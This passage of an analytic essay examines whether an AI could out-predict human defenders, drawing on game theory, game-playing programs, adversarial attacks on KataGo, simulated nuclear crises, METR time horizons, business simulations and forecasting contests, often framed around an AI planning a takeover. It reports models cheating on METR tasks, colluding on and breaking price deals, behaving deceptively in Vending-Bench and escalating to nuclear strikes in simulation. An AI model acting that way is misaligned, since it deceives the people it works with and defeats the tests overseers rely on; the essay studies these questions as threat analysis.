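A defender facing a capable AI therefore needs fresh randomness for each choice. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) prove that in every repeated two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness, players with unlimited computing power need a number of random bits that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also note that people are known to be bad at producing random-looking sequences.

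Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that a player whose random bits fall short of the number of rounds by a fraction γ can lose an average of γ points per round. Someone who plays 1,000 rounds with only 900 coin tosses can lose an average of 0.1 points per round, so the opponent guesses right 55% of the time. The opponent lists every sequence of moves that the 900 tosses could produce, crosses out those that don't match the moves so far, and bets on the next move that appears in most of the remaining sequences.

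No real computer could list 2⁹⁰⁰ sequences, so the defender can protect itself by putting a short random seed into a pseudorandom generator. A good generator stretches the seed into a long sequence that no opponent with feasible computing power can distinguish from coin tosses. Budinich and Fortnow show that this defense works in matching pennies if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hubáček and colleagues called the existence of such functions the major open problem of cryptography.

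Institutions don't always choose their random numbers carefully, even when they have the expertise. The US National Security Agency supplied the "seeds" for widely used elliptic-curve standards, adopted in 2000, without explaining where they came from. The usual story was that an employee had scrambled a joke sentence and then forgotten it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to timestamps instead. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) confirmed this by rewriting the algorithm, which starts an ordinary random-number generator from the clock.

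Each seed is 160 bits long, but Valsorda dates them to 1997–98, a period of only about 63 million seconds. Anyone who guessed the method could try every starting time on an ordinary computer. This did no harm because the seeds were public anyway. But if a defender assigned guards the same way, an attacker who worked out the method could predict the assignments.

A better generator might also fail against an AI that is good at cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improved attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but a comparable result against a defender's generator could expose all the choices made with it. A defender could avoid this weakness by using dice, for example by rolling a ten-sided die 1,000 times to make 1,000 choices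 among ten doors.

Randomising doesn't require much intelligence either. Animals of many species flee erratically from predators, according to *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, although they may simply run away from one that is still distant. The greater difficulty for governments is that they can't remake many important choices every day. A country can vary its patrol routes, but it can't move its power stations. Guards sent to randomly chosen doors also have to walk there, so an attacker who can watch them or read their orders doesn't need to predict which doors will be chosen.

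### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

Two players who don't deliberately randomise may still fail to predict each other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, imagine two people who play matching pennies every day for prizes such as an ice cream cone. Each knows how much they like the prizes but not how much the other does. Both are perfectly rational, so they always follow the plan that is best given what they expect the other to do. A player learns to predict if their forecast probabilities for the other's moves become close to the true ones, apart from occasional errors, even if they can't guess each move.

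Suppose A, who wants to match, expects B to show tails and therefore shows tails. If B also predicts well, B expects this and shows heads, so A's forecast is wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them must randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if its preferences over the four possible outcomes make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. B can have reached only a finite number of forecasts by the time they play, whereas preferences vary continuously, so the probability of an exact balance is zero.

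This reasoning covers players who care only about the current round, while Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the available moves. Before play begins, each player's payoffs are shifted once by small random amounts that only that player knows. For almost all such shifts, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. A draft abstract describes bad forecasts in "almost every time period", but in the published abstract Foster and Young say only that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

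The theorem allows for an AI that learns to predict its opponents while they never learn to predict it. Foster and Young mention an earlier result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that players learn to predict their opponents if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies those opponents actually use. An AI that could consider more kinds of strategy than its opponents might be more likely to meet that condition.

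Foster and Young also assume that the players learn only from each other's observable moves, which excludes spying, reading a rival's code or finding out what the rival wants. Bad forecasts may also do little harm. Either player can choose a move by tossing a coin every day and lose almost nothing on average, because the random shifts in the payoffs are small. A player who tossed a coin when one option was very slightly better would no longer be perfectly rational in Foster and Young's sense, but the other player could learn to predict the odds of each move.

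### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky describes a lead in foresight in terms of which side can predict the other's mistakes. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a site that explains ideas in AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to you if it never makes an error you could systematically predict. Its estimates have no bias you could foresee, and its strategies achieve its goals at least as well as any you can think of. An agent may be efficient in one domain and not in another.

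A superintelligence wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But people shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning they did to correct the estimate. Arbital compares this with the share prices of large companies, which are often wrong, although hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will rise or fall over the next month. An ordinary chess player will never find a better move than a chess program's by studying the board, so the program is efficient relative to that player. Corporations are not efficient, since a company's share price often rises when it dismisses a chief executive whose mistakes investors had noticed years before.

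Efficiency doesn't require complete prediction, so an AI could be efficient despite every limit in Wolpert's theorems. A defence against an efficient AI couldn't rely on it missing a trap that people would have noticed in its place. The definition of efficiency doesn't establish whether an AI would be efficient in war or politics. One commenter on Arbital's page argues that most of the important consequences of advanced AI don't depend on it being better than people in every way. Someone replying to the comment agrees that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

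An efficient agent can also lose. If guards stand at nine of ten doors, chosen at random, nobody can suggest a better door than the one the agent picks, and it still fails 90% of the time. The second reply is right that shared limits don't imply equal foresight, but a large lead in foresight isn't always decisive. It helps most against opponents who are predictable and would otherwise hold a strong position.

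The minimax guarantee also covers only the moves that the players have listed. If a defender guards the ten doors it knows about, an attacker that finds an eleventh gets in every time. Scriven advises anyone who wants to avoid being predicted to conceal their list of options and make it longer. A superintelligence that could search more widely than people would be more likely to find a move the defenders hadn't listed, perhaps a new weapon or an unknown software flaw. The defenders' best response would be to find it first, which they might manage if their own AI systems could search about as well as the attacker.

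## Experiments with AI in games and long tasks

Games have fixed rules, so they can't test whether an AI would find a move that its opponents didn't know was possible. They can show how often a better player wins when neither side can predict everything, and how large a disadvantage that player can overcome. Experiments with long tasks test whether an AI agent recovers from its mistakes, which it would need to do to carry out a plan.

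### Hidden cards and hidden pieces

Pluribus, a 2019 poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat experts without access to their cards. It played 10,000 hands of six-player Texas hold'em over 12 days against five professionals at a time, and won an average of about five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands.

A player's two hidden cards can form 1,326 different hands. The poker program Pluribus gave each hand a probability instead of guessing the right one. It had learned a general strategy by playing against copies of itself, and during a hand it improved on that strategy by searching a few moves ahead. It also worked out how it would bet with every hand it might hold and randomized its choices, so its bets revealed little about its cards.

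Methods like this require too much computation when players can hide much more. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which reached the top three on an online platform, but the best humans remained stronger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

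Ataraxos also learned by playing against itself. Before each move, one of its neural networks generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, producing the more likely ones more often. Ataraxos plays out different moves under these arrangements, raises the probability of the moves that did well, and then picks a move.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, similarly trained an agent to play an online strategy game in which players act in real time and see only part of the map. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

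| Program | Opponent | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 20 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Generals.io agent | One of the two strongest humans | 256 | 189 | 67 | 0 |
| Generals.io agent | The other | 50 | 32 | 18 | 0 |

Niemeijer won only once, even though he had good conditions for finding a weakness in Ataraxos. The games took place over three weeks, he earned extra money for each win or draw, and he knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to his play.

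A lead in skill therefore still matters when information is hidden, but the outcome of a single game remains uncertain. In Generals.io, the two strongest humans won 26% and 36% of their games against the AI. A plan that required five wins in a row for the AI would succeed about 22% of the time against the first player and 11% against the second.

An AI planning a takeover would also lack the conditions that made this training possible. Ataraxos was trained in a simulator that runs millions of moves per second, and Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to help with other strategic problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Nobody has such a simulator for how governments would react to an AI seizing power. The game's rules also fixed which types of piece the opponent had and what each could do, so only their positions were uncertain, whereas one side in a war may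 have a weapon that the other has never heard of.

### How much material better play can replace

Both players in chess can see the whole board, but a strong program can be given a weaker set of pieces than its opponent. Leela Chess Zero (2026), the open-source project behind the program Leela, describes a challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its human opponents started without a knight. Each side had about three minutes for the whole game. Leela scored over 86% in 300 games against international masters and grandmasters, who hold the two highest titles in chess.

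*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) compares handicaps by estimating how many pawns each missing piece is worth at the start of a game. A knight is worth about three, a rook about four and a queen about eight, so giving a queen for a knight is a handicap of about five pawns.

| Leela's handicap | Approximate cost in pawns | Opponents | Time control | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
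| Knight | 3 | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3–4 down with one game left |
| Queen for knight | 5 | International masters and grandmasters | Blitz | Over 86% after 300 games |
| Queen | 8 | Jaan Ehlvest, formerly in the world's top five | Blitz | Three wins, one loss |

The Benjamin score comes from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a thread on a computer-chess forum. With much longer to think, a grandmaster could hold on to an advantage of three pawns, whereas in blitz an advantage of five wasn't nearly enough. So the amount of material that skill can replace depends on how long the weaker player has to think. That amount has also grown. A decade ago, the best programs were roughly even with grandmasters in blitz when they gave up only a knight.

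There is still a limit to the handicap the program can overcome, and results change quickly near it. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts early versions of the program at a rating of about 2250 when giving a queen for a knight and about 1800 when giving a queen. The two handicaps differ by only a knight, but under the usual rating formula, someone who broke even against the first version would score about 93% against the second.

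Leela's success at these odds depends on a rough prediction about people. A position without a queen is lost against perfect play, so a program that assumed perfect play would have little reason to prefer one move to another. According to a comment attributed to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way* (2025), the odds versions assume an opponent of a fixed level, which at queen odds might be an international master playing blitz. Leela doesn't adjust this assumption to the person or the clock. Assuming that opponents will make mistakes helps Leela even though it can't predict which ones a particular opponent will make.

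Odds chess is the most direct evidence here that an AI could start with fewer resources and still win. However, each side in chess gets one move per turn regardless of how many pieces it has, whereas in a war the side with more factories and soldiers can usually do more at once. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also cautions that its statistics may be biased in Leela's favour. Leela's opponents played without computer help, but anyone with an extra knight and an ordinary chess program could beat it comfortably, so defenders with good AI of their own might need only a modest material advantage.

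### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Niemeijer looked for a weakness in Ataraxos over 20 games. In Go, researchers automated the search for weaknesses and ran it for far longer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how they trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though they didn't play strong Go.

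In the most effective attack, KataGo surrounds some of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its practice games from positions of this kind. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), these games made up 0.08% of the total at first and a few tenths of a percent later. The change helped against the original attack, but a newly trained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. A human expert could reproduce the attacks. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network, but new attackers defeated both defences.

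KataGo was not efficient in Arbital's sense, because people could predict one of its mistakes even though it played better than they did in almost every other situation. A superintelligence might also have blind spots, and an opponent could exploit one without matching its general ability. But the researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. People might have similar access to an AI during testing but probably not during a conflict, and a superintelligence could search for its own flaws before then.

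An AI could also train attackers against its own copy of a defender's software, which would help it most where defences are automated.

### Forecasting a rival in simulated nuclear crises

In a political conflict, each side also has to anticipate what the other expects. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns, including three games in which a model faced a copy of itself.

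On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these actions from −95 to 1,000 but didn't show the models the scores. The average gap between the scores of the forecast and actual actions measures how accurately each model predicted its rival.

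| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude made the most accurate forecasts and won the most games overall, not counting games between copies of the same model. This fits the idea that relative foresight matters, but Claude's advantage disappeared in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, so its rivals came to predict restraint. When it was losing and a deadline approached, it escalated sharply.

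In one such game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation, which scores 100. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which scores 725, and the simulation's random accident mechanism raised this to 1,000, which is full nuclear war. Nobody could have predicted the accident, but even without it the forecast would have been 625 points too low. In another game, Gemini wrote that its rival's false alarms might be hiding a real strike but still forecast only a threat. A forecaster with a good average record can still fail on the turn that decides the game. For an AI considering an irreversible strike, accuracy on that turn matters more than the average.

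The averages are also less precise than they look, because the scores of conventional actions lie close together. A forecast of military exercises (40) counts as within 50 points even if the rival launches a full-scale assault (80).

Being unpredictable didn't guarantee success either. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2. Its opponents distrusted it, but it won four of its 12 games against other models. A mixed strategy protects a player only if it uses the right probabilities, and erratic play doesn't necessarily use them.

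Payne's results come from a small number of games. The deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have changed the models' behaviour. The three models also had roughly comparable abilities, so the games don't test the effect of a large lead in foresight. The games also didn't resemble a conflict in which people might give way, because no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

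### How long a task AI agents can complete

A takeover plan might require weeks of varied work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on each task, has the AI attempt it six times, and fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the human time. An AI's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can handle, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

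METR's older set of tasks became too easy for AI models. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold each year.

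The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An extra hour of human time also doesn't always make a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty for AI barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

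Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR couldn't settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives its horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is probably a poor guide to what the model could achieve outside the test, even in a struggle for power where breaking the rules wouldn't disqualify it, because fooling a test doesn't show that it could have done the job.

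METR's standard tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, but models do worse when success requires judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

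This pattern supports Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would be strongest where people can check the result before relying on it. Choosing a strategy for taking power seems more like the judgment tasks than the programming tasks. But the results come from current models, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at most work that requires judgment.

### Whether errors accumulate

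A time horizon doesn't reveal why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord offered a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A longer task has more steps, and each could end the attempt. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time, success declines like a radioactive substance. An agent whose 50% horizon is h completes a task of length t with probability

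S = 2^(−t/h).

This is a continuous version of the earlier calculation for plans in which every step must work. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon.

Ord withdrew the model in February 2026. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. It amounts to

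S = 2^(−(t/h)^k),

where k = 1 means a constant risk and a lower k means that the risk seems to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The curves agree at the 50% horizon but differ a great deal elsewhere:

| | A tenth of the 50% horizon | The 50% horizon | Ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
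| AI agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

Compared with constant risk, the flexible curve predicts more success on very long tasks but less on tasks that require high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, constant risk implies that it would complete tasks of up to 35 minutes 99% of the time. With k = 0.6, this falls to two minutes. Ord warns that METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than Hamilton's, and that the data don't show which is right. The 99% horizon matters for plans with many steps that must all succeed.

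If the risk fell during a task, agents that survived the early steps might be correcting their errors. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish that the risk falls, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, are easy and half are hard. An agent has a constant risk of failure on each, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. Its overall success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. Although the risk never falls within any task, the success rate drops by 27 percentage points over the first hour and by only 11 over the last eight, because almost all attempts at hard tasks have failed by the eighth hour.

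Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If some tasks are too hard for an agent, it will fail them every time. METR found roughly this with GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In Zhao's model, if the risk of failure were constant within each task, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four would be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding once. But Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In the model, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so the risk would rise during a task, which is the opposite of what the simple curves suggest.

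Even this conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the corresponding assumption on computer-generated tasks whose steps a program could check. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists included with the longer tasks. METR's data therefore don't settle whether errors accumulate, but Zhao's experiments suggest that lengthening a plan can make its early steps harder as well as add more chances to fail.

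### Running a business for a simulated year

Business simulations let researchers watch what an agent does after a mistake. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's business failed after about 18 simulated days because the model believed that a delivery had arrived before it had. The model gave faulty instructions for restocking the machine, then looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closing, and complained about fees that continued afterwards. It could have recovered by waiting for the delivery and trying again.

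More recent agents can keep a business going much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who act against the agent's interests. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a year-long contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the competitors agree on a minimum price, but soon undercut it.

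A higher balance doesn't necessarily mean better foresight. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that several Claude models behaved deceptively in it, so some of the profit may have come from breaking promises.

Simple rules also remain hard to beat. *AutoVend* (2026) gives agents a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, and charges them for each restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a fixed rule for managing stock. Barak and Edelman would predict this for long horizons, although the rule came from people who already understood the problem. Nobody has a comparable rule for seizing power or for stopping an AI from doing so.

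Mistakes are also easier to recover from in these simulations than they would be in a takeover attempt. An agent sees its sales as it goes along and can make up for a bad week, and its competitors can't switch it off.

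## How well AI forecasts real events

Business simulations leave out most of what makes politics hard to predict. Forecasting contests are a more realistic test, because participants give probabilities for real events in advance and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (o − p)² over all the questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an election win, 30% to a ceasefire and 10% to a bank failure, and only the election win happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the score is about 0.047. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

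If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term comes from the forecaster's error and is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true chance. It is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance, so even an ideal forecaster scores poorly on questions close to a toss-up.

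A good score may also mean only that the questions were easy. If 10% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing models' forecasts on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with a forecast based only on the overall frequency of events. Luck can also determine which forecaster scores better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster who gives the right probabilities loses 24% of 50-question contests to one who adds a good deal of random noise to them.

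### AI against superforecasters and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. "Market" questions come from platforms where people bet on or forecast events, and more often concern something that happens only once.

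When the institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). That gap of 0.02 is about how far a forecaster who missed every true probability by 14 percentage points would trail one who knew them all. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

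AI probably caught up with superforecasters by July. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

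The margins at the top are small. ForecastBench also reports a score from 0 to 100, on which an uninformed guess gets 50. The forecasting company Lightning Rod reports that in early July the superforecasters scored 69.3 and its own model, then in fourth place, scored 67.7.

The human forecasts date from 2024, however, and the newer models answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the models keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with stay fixed. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that success on many questions about weather, sports and finance depends more on access to data than on judgment, and that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good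 Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

Prediction markets set a different standard, because anyone can copy the market price. Vaticinus Research (2026) examined 25 ForecastBench rounds in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* and found that the leading models added almost nothing to the price, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added much more, though the data included only one round of their forecasts. If the result for models holds up, a good score on market questions is little evidence that a model can predict better than an opponent who reads the price. But there would be no market price for the secret intentions of a government or of an AI preparing a takeover.

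### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of outdated human forecasts by giving professionals and AI bots the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots.

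On a yes/no question, the comparison score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened divided by the probability that the professionals gave to it. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for each season:

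| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The sample is too small to establish whether the bots or the professionals forecast better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them in spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest advantage. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the others, though there were few questions of some types.

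Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. The combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots made it less accurate.

AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete individually. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that bots held five of the top ten places on August 20. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had judged that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. Winning a contest with many entrants takes some luck as well as skill,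 so the comparison between teams is better evidence of who is more accurate on average.

### Forecasts over longer periods

All the spring questions were about events between January and May 2026, so they can't test Barak and Edelman's claim that a superintelligence would have little advantage in multi-year planning.

Company accounts allow a longer test because researchers can score forecasts against decades of past results. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) presents a model that forecasts accounts up to five years ahead. The model explained 39% of the variation one quarter ahead and 22.5% five years ahead. A simpler machine-learning method did slightly better one quarter ahead but worse from three quarters ahead onward, so forecasters with similar short-range accuracy can differ at long range. General-purpose language models did worse than nearly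 all the specialised models, even though their training data included the forecast period.

Share prices are much less predictable than accounts. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) tests a forecasting model over periods of up to 128 time steps. Over 128 steps, the model was right 63% of the time about whether a group of NASDAQ shares would rise or fall, but always predicting a rise would have been right 71% of the time. The study found no skill beyond that rule at any horizon.

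Longer horizons don't lower every model's score. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), two models trained for the task did worse over long periods than short ones, and the better model's score fell from 56.4 to 52.3. The score of GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, rose from 48.9 to 57.4. So how far ahead someone can usefully forecast depends on what they are forecasting and how. Company accounts probably stay predictable because a company usually changes little from one year to the next.

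Politics seems harder to forecast over several years, though the evidence is thinner. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, while most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not. This is only one person's forecast, but a plan to take over the world would depend heavily on the subjects Kokotajlo found harder to predict.

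General forecasting skill doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts in a fast-changing field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, which it then did.

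### Whether prediction has a ceiling

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how predictable people's lives are. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about more than 4,000 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

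The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

Larger datasets have since made some life outcomes easier to predict. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a system similar to a language model on detailed records from Denmark, a country of about six million people. It predicted early deaths better than actuarial tables and older machine-learning methods. Death is a different outcome from school grades, so this result doesn't show that a larger model would have done much better in the Fragile Families Challenge.

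Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with a huge amount of information about users, content and past success, their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network. In the simulations, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of a very uniform system could in principle do much better, but even slight uncertainty about the quality of each post sharply reduced how accurately anyone could predict its spread.

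These results combine two kinds of limit on forecasting accuracy. One is missing data. If someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a cup, nobody else can guess the result better than chance without looking under the cup. The other is that some events may not be predictable from anything that exists yet. If the coin will be tossed tomorrow, there may be nothing anyone can look at today that reveals the result.

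*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) expresses the limit in terms of entropy. Let Y be the outcome at some future time and I the information the forecaster has now. The most that any forecast can improve on the base rate, if one scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, is

H(Y) − H(Y | I),

where H(Y | I) is the uncertainty that remains after taking I into account. If the difference is close to zero, better modelling can't help much. But a forecaster who obtains new information changes I, which can raise the limit. Only when I includes everything that anyone could learn in time does the limit come from the world.

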